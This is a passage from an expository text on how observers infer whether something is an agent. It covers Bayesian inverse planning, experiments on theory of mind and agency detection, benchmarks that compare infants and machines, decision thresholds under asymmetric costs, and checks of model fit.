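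An example with invented numbers shows how the equation produces this inference. Suppose that going around takes one step more than using the gap for a dot that wants B, and one step less for a dot that wants A. With β = 2, the shorter route is e², or 7.4, times as likely as the longer one, so the probability of going around is 0.88 under goal A and 0.12 under goal B. If A and B were equally likely beforehand, seeing the dot go around raises the probability of A to 0.88, but only because the dot could have used the gap instead.

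Baker and colleagues compared several versions of the model. In the simplest, the agent has one goal throughout. In another, the goal can change after any action with probability γ. In a third, the agent can stop on the way to its goal. They also tested a motion cue, which assumes that the agent wants whatever it last moved towards. This is equivalent to the changing-goal version with γ = 1.

The version with changing goals matched people's ratings best in this experiment, with β = 2 and γ = 0.25. At that rate, a goal has only a 24 per cent chance of staying the same for five moves, so the observer soon discounts old moves. The switching prior on the balloon grid makes a change of goal much less likely, with a probability of only 1 in 31 by step 30. The dot left a visible trail, so people weren't simply forgetting the earlier moves. But several of the paths looked like a change of mind, so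 the high value of γ may partly reflect the choice of displays.

A model that assumes an agent knows the whole maze can't explain why the agent would search for something that isn't there. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) tested such a case in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*. A student looking for lunch sees a Korean food truck but walks past it to look around the corner of a building. He finds a Lebanese truck there and goes back to the Korean one. People who saw this concluded that he liked Mexican food best and had thought the Mexican truck might be around the corner, although the scene contained no Mexican truck.

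Their model infers beliefs and desires together. For every combination, it calculates what the student would see from each spot, how that would change his beliefs and what he would then do. They compared it with three simpler models. The first assumes that he always knows where the trucks are, the second assumes that he doesn't mind how far he walks, and the third predicts people's ratings from a weighted sum of motion cues, such as whether he moved towards a truck. In a second experiment, participants couldn't see the trucks and had to infer where each one was from how somebody searched for them. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's average ratings.

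| Model | What he wants | What he believed at the start | Where the hidden trucks are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs, desires and costs | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| He always knows where the trucks are | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Motion cues | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The motion cues do as well as the full model on beliefs, so that column doesn't favour either account. The other columns favour the full model. The full model also needed less adjustment than the motion model, which used ten fitted weights in the first experiment and 48 in the second. However, the correlation for desires is weaker evidence than it looks. The scenarios fall into seven types, such as "checks the far spot and comes back", and people gave similar ratings to all the scenarios of a type. Once Baker and colleagues controlled for type, the model's predictions about desires had almost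 no correlation with people's ratings (0.07), so the original correlation mainly reflects differences between the seven types.

These experiments assume that an agent with a goal is present and test only how people infer which goal it has. In the 2009 study, the researchers told participants that every dot was a member of an intelligent alien species on its way to a goal. In the food-truck study, the researchers generated 78 scenarios and left five out of the analysis because they didn't fit the assumption of a rational agent. Those five would be the most interesting for agent detection, since a model without goals might have explained them better. The thesis *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2012) extends inverse planning to chasing and fleeing, but it also assumes from the start that both parties have goals, and infers which interactive goals those are.

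### Deciding what kind of mind is there

The 2009 paper mentions inferring whether something is an intentional agent as a possible extension. *Mental inference*, by Burger and Jara-Ettinger, moves towards this by modelling how people tell what kind of mind they are looking at. It points out that people think of babies, pets and wild animals as having different kinds of minds. Each kind of mind is a generative model, meaning one that can produce behaviour, and the observer chooses between them by Bayes' rule.

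Suppose a toy rolls behind a sofa. An animal that remembers unseen objects goes to the sofa with probability 0.9. An animal that represents only what it can see picks one of four directions at random, so it goes to the sofa with probability 0.25. One trip to the sofa favours the memory hypothesis by 3.6 to 1, and three trips favour it by 47 to 1. The calculation doesn't require knowing why the animal wants the toy.

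Burger and Jara-Ettinger showed people short films in the style of Heider and Simmel and asked them to infer what the agent's mind could represent. They did so accurately from a few seconds of film. Extending the method to full agent detection would require adding a model of a device, which has no goals or beliefs. Since people can tell one kind of mind from another so quickly, they could perhaps also tell a mind from a device, but the experiment didn't test this.

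Somebody designed the behaviour in films like these, possibly to make it look alive. Peter Pantelis, Jacob Feldman and colleagues avoided this problem in a 2016 study by asking people to judge virtual agents whose behaviour had evolved in a simulation. Researchers can inspect the program behind such an agent, even though nobody wrote it to look purposeful.

### Adding physics to the planner

In the mazes, a dot moves in the direction it chooses. In Heider and Simmel's film, shapes also bump, push and block each other, so an observer has to separate what a shape was trying to do from what happened to it. In *Adventures in Flatland*, Shu, Kryven and colleagues generated scenes of this kind automatically and asked people to interpret them. Their model combines inverse planning with a physics engine, and plans in a hierarchy of goals and smaller steps. It explained people's interpretations better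 than two alternatives based on motion cues, one using hand-picked cues and the other using cues learned by a neural network.

In March 2026, Ying, Huang and colleagues published a larger study, *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics*. They made 500 animations in which two shapes move around a walled space containing objects and four marked corners. Each shape has one of 36 goals, such as moving an object to a particular corner or stopping the other shape from doing so. The shapes differ in strength, and each sees only part of the scene.

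Their model, SIMPLE, explains an animation with a hypothesis about six things: the goal of each shape, its attitude to the other and its strength. It tests a hypothesis in four steps:

1. Guess a hypothesis from features of the motion.
2. Simulate what would happen if the hypothesis were true. A planner chooses the shapes' actions, and a physics engine works out the results, including collisions.
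3. Compare the simulated paths with the real ones. The log-likelihood falls in proportion to the distance between them, added up over the whole animation.
4. Pick a stretch of the animation, usually one where the simulation went wrong, make a new guess from that stretch, and accept or reject it by a rule that favours better explanations.

Like the architecture that Gao and colleagues propose, this uses quick cues to suggest explanations and a slower model of planning to judge them.

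On 100 test animations, people identified the right goal 78 per cent of the time and the right relationship (friendly, neutral or adversarial) 89 per cent of the time. SIMPLE was more accurate than a neural network trained on the animations, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (since replaced by newer models) and a version of inverse planning without physics. Its correlation with people's answers was 0.82 for goals and 0.78 for relationships, while the other models' correlations were below 0.6.

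In the most revealing animations, the two shapes were trying to move the same object to different places. Both hold on to it and move together, much as they would if they were carrying it as a team. The neural network got the relationship wrong in all of these animations, often classifying the shapes as collaborators. SIMPLE got 91 per cent of the relationships right, because two shapes with a shared destination wouldn't move so jerkily. However, it identified only 59 per cent of the goals, compared with 76 per cent for people, and often inferred that one shape was just trying to obstruct the other.

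The comparison probably favours SIMPLE, since the animations also came from a simulator with planning agents. But the animations don't seem unnatural. Ying and colleagues had people control the shapes in the same setting, and asked other participants how likely a human would be to behave like the shapes they saw. On a scale of 1 to 5, the average was 4.06 for the human-controlled shapes and 3.98 for the computer-controlled ones.

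SIMPLE also assumes that agents are present, because all its hypotheses give every shape a goal. Adding a hypothesis in which a shape has no goal should be fairly easy, since the physics engine already moves objects that have none. The model could simulate a shape that only drifts and gets pushed, and compare its path with the real one. A Bayes factor between the two kinds of hypothesis would then test for an agent even when things also move for ordinary physical reasons.

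SIMPLE is also slow, because every guess needs a simulation. Ying and colleagues don't think it describes how people make such judgements so fast. They suggest that people may often use simple heuristics, or a learned shortcut that approximates the full calculation.

### Finding a partner by touch

The observers in all these experiments only watch, but an observer who takes part can also act on something and notice whether it responds. Infants are sensitive to such responses long before they can reason about them. Csibra describes a study in which 12-month-olds followed the "gaze" of a faceless object if it had reacted to their movements and sounds, and another in which 10-month-olds treated a robot similarly.

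Infants can also detect agents by watching two other things respond to each other. Beier and Carey (2013) argue that this depends on a separate mechanism from the one infants use when something responds to them. Earlier work suggests that a response to the infants themselves is enough for them to detect an agent, but when they watch others interact, their conclusions depend on the context.

Malika Auvray, Charles Lenay and John Stewart designed an experiment in 2009, known as perceptual crossing, that reduces interaction to almost nothing. Two blindfolded people sit apart, and each moves a cursor left and right along the same invisible line. A person feels a tap on the finger whenever their cursor touches something. There are three things to touch:

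- the other person's cursor;
- a fixed object;
- a moving lure, which stays at a constant distance from the other person's cursor and copies its every movement.

The task is to click whenever you think you have touched the other person. This is hard because the lure moves exactly as the person does, so a Bayes factor based on the movements alone would be equally high for both. However, the other person also feels the contact when your cursors meet, which doesn't happen when you touch the lure.

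| Object | Share of all contacts | Share of all clicks | Clicks relative to contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other person | 52% | 66% | 1.3 |
| Moving lure | 15% | 23% | 1.5 |
| Fixed object | 33% | 11% | 0.3 |

Two-thirds of the clicks were correct. People clicked on the partner almost three times as often as on the lure, but only because they met the partner more often. A touch from the lure was at least as likely to produce a click as a touch from the partner (last column), so the click counts don't show that people could tell the two apart.

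People tend to turn back when they feel something. If two people touch, both turn back and touch again, and this can continue for some time. If one person touches the other's lure and turns back, the other has felt nothing and keeps moving, taking the lure away. Contact between two people therefore tends to last longer than contact with a lure, even before anyone judges which is which.

The result was different for the fixed object, the only one of the three that stays in place. People touched it often but seldom clicked, so they must have recognised it from the taps.

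The click data show that the pair solved the problem together, but not that either person noticed the contingency. An observer who used the contingency could do better. Suppose the partner comes back after a touch 80 per cent of the time and the lure 30 per cent of the time. One return favours the partner by 2.7 to 1, and five in a row favour the partner by about 135 to 1. Somebody who waited for several returns before clicking would rarely choose the lure. To make this calculation, the observer has to include their own movements in the model of what they are touching, because the other object's path alone does not distinguish the partner from the lure.

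### Machines and infant displays

The infant experiments can also test machines, because they need no language. In *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)*, Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues turned them into overhead animations of simple shapes in a grid. In each test, the viewer sees eight introductory videos and then two possible endings. The surprising ending usually looks more like the introduction, so a viewer who only matches appearances will find the wrong ending surprising. Researchers measure an infant's surprise by looking time and a machine's by its largest error in predicting the next movement or frame.

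Gandhi and colleagues tested three neural networks trained on thousands of ordinary examples. Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (*Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, 2023) then showed videos from the benchmark to 11-month-olds, with 47 to 49 infants in each task. The table shows whether the infants looked significantly longer at the surprising ending, and how often the networks scored that ending as more surprising than the other on the full benchmark (chance is 50 per cent).

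| What the viewer should expect | Infants | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| An agent goes to the same object after it has moved | Yes | 26–48% |
| A new agent need not share the old one's preference | No | 48–50% |
| An agent may choose another object if its favourite is blocked | No | 74–82% |
| An efficient agent takes the short way when a barrier has gone or moved | Yes | 93–100% |
| An agent that has moved inefficiently may do so again | No | 50–74% |
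| An agent fetches a key only when it needs one | No | 67–80% |

The networks' strengths and weaknesses suggest that they learned habits of movement. They predicted short routes almost perfectly, and they had been trained only on agents that took short routes. When the two objects swapped places, one network predicted that the agent would go to the old place, so it did worse than chance. The other two mostly predicted that the agent would go to the closer object. The high scores on the key have a similar explanation, because a network that always predicts a straight path to the object will be right whenever the key is useless. When a barrier blocked the object, the scores fell to between 47 and 63 per cent.

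The infants' results are a weaker standard than the benchmark's name suggests. The infants showed the expected surprise in only two of the six tasks, and one of those results was barely significant (p = 0.049). Stojnić and colleagues also found that all three networks matched the infants' pattern of surprise across the six tasks less closely than a dummy model that never registered surprise. The infants may have failed some tasks for reasons unrelated to what the tasks were testing. For instance, they had no experience with the key, and they may have looked at a new agent just because it was interesting.

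The task with the inefficient agent matters most for agent detection, because the viewer has seen the shape take eight detours when nothing was in the way, and so has reason to doubt that it is an efficient agent. But the two papers differ on the right answer. Gandhi and colleagues counted it as a mistake if a network still predicted that such an agent would become efficient. Stojnić and colleagues conclude that infants expect this by default, and list this expectation among the things the networks lack. Their evidence is weak, since the infants' surprise in this task was not significant, although it also did not differ significantly from their surprise in the task with the efficient agent.

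Earlier infant studies also conflict. Gergely and colleagues found no expectation of efficient movement after the pointless jumps, but according to Stojnić and colleagues, Liu and Spelke (2016) found that infants expect even a previously inefficient agent to move efficiently once a new obstacle appears. In a Bayesian model, the prediction depends on the prior for the rationality parameter. An observer who starts out confident that agents are efficient may still expect efficiency after eight detours, especially if the new scene looks like a different situation.

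Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues applied a model of this kind to the benchmark in 2022, in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*. The model starts with a prior over how efficient agents are and what they prefer, updates both from the eight introductory videos, and was almost perfectly accurate on most of the tasks. In 2024 Matteo Bortoletto, Lei Shi and Andreas Bulling reported a neural network that set new records on three of the benchmark's five groups of tasks. Their network first represents each scene as a set of objects and the relations between them.

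## Setting the evidence threshold and checking the winning model

Someone who suspects that another agent is present usually has to decide how to act. A walker who hears a rustle in the undergrowth, and thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of a predator, can run or carry on. The right choice depends on both that probability and how bad each mistake would be.

### From a probability to an action

Let p be the posterior probability of a predator. Running from nothing is a false alarm, with cost F. Carrying on when there is a predator is a miss, with cost M. If the right choice costs nothing in either case, running has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F and carrying on has an expected cost of p × M. Running is therefore cheaper when

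p > F / (F + M).

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 50 per cent. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 per cent. For someone deciding whether to accuse a colleague of sabotage, a false alarm might be 99 times as bad as a miss, and the threshold would be 99 per cent.

The same rule works in nats. The observer should act when

log Bayes factor + log prior odds > ln(F / M).

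A miss that is 99 times as costly lowers the evidence needed by ln 99, or 4.6 nats.

At p = 2 per cent, the expected loss is 0.98 for running and 1.98 for carrying on, counting a false alarm as 1. The walker should therefore run while remaining 98 per cent sure that nothing is there. Forty-nine out of fifty such runs will be false alarms, but none of them involves a false belief. *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs* distinguishes in this way between beliefs in error, which the available evidence doesn't fully justify, and choices in error. The walker runs because a miss would be much worse than a false alarm, so having run is no reason to conclude that something was probably there.

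### Whether people over-detect agents

The anthropologist Stewart Guthrie proposed in 1980 that people often see human-like agents where there are none, and that religion is a by-product of these mistakes. In 2000 the psychologist Justin Barrett named the supposed mechanism the hypersensitive agency detection device. In Barrett's version, the device mainly strengthens beliefs in gods and spirits that a culture already has, and it is more active when people feel in danger.

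Both accounts rely on Guthrie's "better safe than sorry" principle, as Andersen (2019) explains in *Predictive coding in agency detection*. Mistaking a stick for a snake does little harm, but the reverse mistake may be fatal. Error management theory generalises this. If people repeatedly face a decision where one kind of mistake does more harm than the other, natural selection should favour making the less harmful mistake more often.

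This argument supports a low threshold for action, but Guthrie and Barrett need more than that. Evolution could have produced the same behaviour by exaggerating the belief, since somebody who multiplied the odds of a predator by 99 and ran at even odds would run on the same occasions. But the exaggerated belief would also affect decisions in which a false alarm does more harm, such as whether to throw the only spear. It would be safer to keep the belief accurate and use a different threshold for each decision. Andersen similarly asks how a system that keeps detecting agents that aren't there could be accurate enough for people to hunt large game together.

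The theory also doesn't predict the direction of a bias until somebody specifies how bad each kind of error is. *The Interpersonal ELIZA Effect*, which applies the theory to people who overestimate how well others understand them, acknowledges this and simply assumes that a miss is worse than a false alarm.

### Experiments with threat

If danger makes the mechanism more active, frightened people should report more agents that aren't there. *The boundary conditions of the hypersensitive agency detection device* (Maij, van Schie and van Elk, 2019) reports six experiments that tested this with 233 participants. Most of the experiments used a walking human figure made of 12 moving dots, hidden among 48, 96 or 192 other dots. On half the trials, the researchers scrambled the figure's dots so there was no walker to see.

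They measured each person's leaning towards one answer with the criterion from signal detection theory:

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)].

The hit rate is how often the person says "yes" when there is a walker, and the false-alarm rate is how often they say it when there isn't. The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Someone with 50 per cent hits and 16 per cent false alarms has c = −½ × (0 − 1) = 0.5. A positive c means the person leans towards "absent", and a negative c means they lean towards "present". Their sensitivity, d′, is the difference between the two z-values, here 1, and measures how well they can tell the two kinds of trial apart.

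The last column of the table gives the p-value, the probability of a shift in c at least as large as the observed one if threat had no effect.

| Threat | Comparison | What people had to detect | People analysed | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures of snakes, guns and the like | Equally exciting pictures, such as skydivers | Walker | 30 | 0.72 |
| The same pictures | Equally unpleasant pictures, such as dirty toilets | Walker | 32 | 0.18 |
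| Horror music | Neutral music | Walker | 31 | 0.07 |
| Horror music | Neutral music, with a separate group | Walker | 58 | 0.16 |
| Horror music | Neutral music | Intentional movement of shapes | 37 | 0.82 |
| Dark basement in virtual reality | Desert in virtual reality | Voice in white noise | 31 | 0.26 |

None of the shifts was statistically significant. The second experiment was a poor test because people found the snakes and guns no more frightening than the dirty toilets. The basement raised anxiety the most, from an average of 1.8 to 2.8 on a five-point scale, but people reported slightly more voices in the desert.

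In every experiment except the one with moving shapes, people leaned towards "absent", whether or not they felt threatened. With the shapes they leaned slightly the other way, and saw intention in 55 per cent of the random movements. People falsely detected an agent on 26 per cent of the trials without one, which Maij and colleagues take as support for the idea that people detect agents easily. But anyone who can't see clearly will make some false alarms, so the criterion is a better test of bias, and in most of the experiments it showed a bias towards "absent".

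These experiments have an important limitation. For an observer with accurate beliefs, the best criterion is

c = [log prior odds against an agent + ln(F / M)] / d′,

if the evidence follows two normal curves of equal width. Missing an agent did no harm, and the share of trials with an agent was the same with or without the threat, so the best criterion was the same too. It was zero in the experiments with walkers and voices, where half of the trials had an agent, and above zero for the moving shapes, where only a third of the videos showed intentional movement. People who adjust their threshold to the real costs had no reason to change it. The results therefore count against a built-in bias that any fear switches on, but they don't show how people behave when the agent itself is the danger.

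Later studies using electric shocks have a similar limitation but agree with these results. Silva, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the use of visual predictions in social scenarios*, asked 66 people whether a second figure was hidden in noise beside a clearly visible one. The threat of a shock raised average anxiety from 8 to 38 out of 100 but didn't shift the criterion (Bayes factor of 6 to 1 in favour of no effect). People did report the hidden figure more readily when the visible one was gesturing towards its position. In *Acute threat enhances perceptual sensitivity without affecting the decision criterion*, the threat of a shock made people slightly better at detecting a target, again without shifting the criterion. *The effect of anxiety and its interplay with social cues* found that a frightened onlooker's face made people readier to see an action as aggressive, but that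 the threat of a shock didn't.

In *Revisiting Feeling of Threat and Agency Detection*, Szymanek, Nenadalová and Van Leeuwen (2024) tested a threat that came from the agents themselves. Participants spent five minutes in a foggy virtual forest and pressed a button whenever they detected one of the "beings" that supposedly lived there, though the forest was in fact empty. The researchers told one group that the beings were hostile and the other that they were neutral, and led both to expect the same number of beings. Among the 199 people in the final sample, those told the beings were hostile averaged 4.9 detections, compared with 3.1 in the other group.

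That looks like a large difference, but the numbers varied so much between people (one pressed the button 61 times) that the p-value was 0.06. But a separate test couldn't rule out an effect big enough to matter. People who reported more anxiety did detect more beings, with a correlation of 0.24, though they filled in the anxiety questionnaire afterwards, so hearing "beings" may have made them anxious. Many of the detections were sounds, and some people realised they had been hearing their own footsteps.

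### What remains of the hypothesis

In Andersen's alternative, people detect agents by combining a prior with the evidence, as in Bayes' rule, and not through a special device. They detect agents that aren't there when they expect agents and the evidence is unreliable. Szymanek, Senderecka and Hohol (2026) tested this in *I see moving people*, using walkers made of dots. They told one group that 75 per cent of the displays contained a walker and the other group that 25 per cent did, when the true figure was 50 per cent for both.

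The group that expected more walkers said "yes" more readily. Its criterion was lower by 0.27 with the least noise and by 0.53 with the most. The formula for the best criterion predicts this growth, because it divides the prior odds by d′, which falls as noise increases. But it also predicts a much bigger difference, 2.2 at a d′ of 1, for people who fully believed what the researchers told them. The effect also disappeared among the 26 people who guessed the purpose of the study early on, so some of it may have been a readiness to say "yes" rather than a change in what people saw.

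Noise by itself made people lean further towards answering "absent", although over-detection should be worst when the evidence is ambiguous. Neither study by Szymanek's groups found a clear link between detecting agents that weren't there and holding religious or supernatural beliefs. Maij and colleagues didn't find one either, but few of the people in the forest or in Maij's experiments were religious.

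People detect agents that aren't there, and expecting agents makes this more likely. They may still have a general bias towards seeing intention in movement, or a bias that appears only when the agent itself is dangerous. There is little support for an oversensitive detection mechanism that fear makes even more sensitive.

### The cost of searching

An observer who checks too many objects can also detect agents that aren't there. The fastest route to the magenta balloon favoured the agent model by 6.85 nats, or about 940 to 1. That is strong evidence if the observer had picked out the balloon beforehand, but much weaker if the balloon was the best match among a million objects.

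To see why, suppose that the device model is correct. The average Bayes factor for an agent is then 1, because weighting M_g / M_d by M_d and summing over all possible paths gives the sum of M_g, which is 1. A device therefore reaches a Bayes factor of k with probability at most 1/k. Among a million devices, as many as 1,060 on average could look at least as purposeful as the magenta-seeker by chance. To keep the expected number of false hits to at most one, the observer has to require a log Bayes factor of ln 1,000,000 = 13.8 nats.

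Working from the prior odds leads to the same conclusion. If one candidate in a million is an agent and nothing indicates which, each candidate's log odds of being an agent start at −13.8 nats. An advantage of 6.85 nats raises them to about −7, which is still 1,060 to 1 against.

Searching through goals requires the same penalty as searching through systems. An observer who tries a million goals and keeps the best one should subtract 13.8 nats from that goal's score. But if all million were in the agent mixture with equal weights, the marginal likelihood already includes this penalty, and subtracting it again would count it twice. The full penalty can also be too large when candidates overlap, since a million nearly identical sets of cells give fewer than a million independent chances of a fluke.

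New data can correct for a wide search. The observer can take the thousand or so best candidates and watch them do something else. A device among them has at most one chance in a thousand of reaching 1,000 to 1 on the new data, so only about one device should pass both rounds.

Base rates enter the calculation in the same way, and the search penalty is a special case of them. If a thousand of the million candidates are agents, each starts at log-odds of −6.9 nats, and the magenta-seeker's evidence brings it to almost exactly even odds. An observer for whom a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm should act on that. If only one of the million is an agent, the same evidence leaves a probability of 0.1 per cent, which is too low for that observer to act on.

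Similarly, if a predator causes one in 5,000 of the rustles a walker hears in the woods, a rustle alone puts the probability of a predator at 0.02 per cent, well below the threshold of 1 per cent. Even a cautious walker should therefore ignore most rustles and run only from a sound that is at least 50 times as likely to be heard when the cause is a predator as when it is something else.

### When the better model is still bad

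All these calculations assume that one of the listed models is roughly right. A posterior only divides belief among those models, so it could give a 92 per cent probability that a random walk on the balloon grid was a device, even though neither model did better than uniform guessing. Comparing the winning model with uniform guessing is the easiest check of absolute fit and takes almost no extra work.

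Another check is to test the model on behaviour that played no part in choosing it. Adding up log loss one move at a time already does this if the observer fixed the list of models beforehand. If the observer thought of a goal only after seeing the path, the goal should be tested on the next path. Suppose such a goal has a loss of 0.5 nats per move on the fifty moves that suggested it, but 1.5 on the next fifty. It then predicts the new moves worse than uniform guessing among four moves, which has a loss of 1.39.

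A model can pass both checks and still be wrong. Suppose an agent model has a slip rate of 10 per cent, with the slips divided equally among three wrong moves, and the object slips 21 times in 100 moves. The model's loss is 80 nats, far better than the 139 nats for uniform guessing. But if the model were right, we would expect a loss of about 43 nats, give or take 10. An agent with that slip rate would slip 21 times or more in about one run in 1,200.

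Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?*, developed a general test of this kind for an observer who interacts with another agent. It checks a single model without comparing it with a rival:

1. At each step, record what the other agent did and the probability that the model gave to each possible action.
2. Use the model to generate imaginary sequences of actions for the same situations. Fifty were usually enough.
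3. Score the real sequence and the imaginary ones, for example by how probable each action was compared with the likeliest action at that step.
4. Reject the model if the real score is too unusual among the imaginary ones, with a p-value below 0.01.

In 1,000 simulated interactions of 10,000 steps each, half with a correct model and half with a wrong one, the test was almost always right when it used a suitable score. It was very bad at rejecting wrong models when the score compared only how often each action occurred overall, because the simulated agents changed their action probabilities at every step but used every action about equally often in the long run.

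The test was less reliable with agents that adapted to the other player in simple games. Some of these agents followed decision trees that branched on the other player's past moves. If the observer never made a certain move, the agent never used the matching branch, and a model that was wrong only about that branch passed the test. Results improved significantly when the observer moved at random. Even a perfect fit covers only the situations that have come up, which is also the reason for moving the mouse's cheese.

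An object may still be an agent even if the test rejects the observer's model of it. The object with 21 slips may be a clumsier balloon-seeker than the observer assumed. With enough data, the test will also reject models that are good enough for any practical purpose. If a model assumes a slip rate of 10 per cent and the true rate is 11 per cent, the object would make about 100 more slips than predicted over 10,000 moves, a difference of more than three standard deviations. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy recommend combining the p-value with other evidence.

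Ignoring a bad fit can leave an observer stuck. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015) describes a player who has to choose the same action as a partner, and whose only hypothesis is that the partner alternates right, left, right, left. If the partner instead alternates left, right, left, right, the player will choose the wrong action every time and have no other hypothesis to switch to.

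### A rival that nobody listed

Given even prior odds, the object that came out at the magenta balloon in the ten-fork maze was 89 times as likely to be a balloon-seeker as a coin-like device. Suppose the observer now learns that somebody hung the balloons this morning, and that the object took the same route yesterday, when every exit was empty.

This suggests a third model, habit, in which the object repeats each of yesterday's turns with probability 0.9. Yesterday's path doesn't favour any of the models, since there was no balloon to seek and no earlier route to repeat. With equal priors, today's path gives these results:

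| Model | Probability of today's path | Posterior without habit | Posterior with habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon-seeker | 0.087 | 98.9% | 20% |
| Coin | 0.001 | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| Habit | 0.349 | – | 80% |

The comparison now favors a different model, although the object's path today is the same as before. The habit model is favored by 4 to 1 because it predicted one particular route, while the balloon-seeker model divided its probability among four balloons. An imitation model would do equally well if the object had been following something else through the maze.

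No check of absolute fit would have revealed the problem, because a balloon-seeker with a slip rate of 10 per cent is quite likely to make ten correct turns out of ten. The observer has to think of the rival model, habit, and can then test it by moving the magenta balloon to an exit whose route differs from the old one at the first two forks. If the object takes the new route at both forks, the odds change from 4 to 1 in favour of habit to about 20 to 1 in favour of a balloon-seeker.

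If the balloons had already been there yesterday, the habit model would also have to account for yesterday's route. Under that model the route could only be ten coin flips, and the two days together would favour the balloon-seeker model by 89 to 1. A habit explains why behaviour repeats but not why it began, so the observer should score the habit model on all the data, including the data that suggested it.

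### Signs of failure and what to do

| Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The winner predicts no better than uniform guessing | Add uniform guessing to the list and look for better variables |
| The winner does well on old behaviour and badly on new | Discard the old score and judge by new behaviour only |
| The loss is far above what the winning model itself predicts | Change the slip rate or the goals, then compare the models again |
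| The candidate or goal came from a wide search | Subtract the log of the number tried, or test it again on new data |
| A plausible change in the base rate reverses the decision | Collect more evidence, or choose an action that is cheap if wrong |
| Past behaviour predicts the path as well as the goal does | Add habit and imitation, then move the goal |
| The observer has seen only one kind of situation | Change the situation, or the observer's own behaviour |
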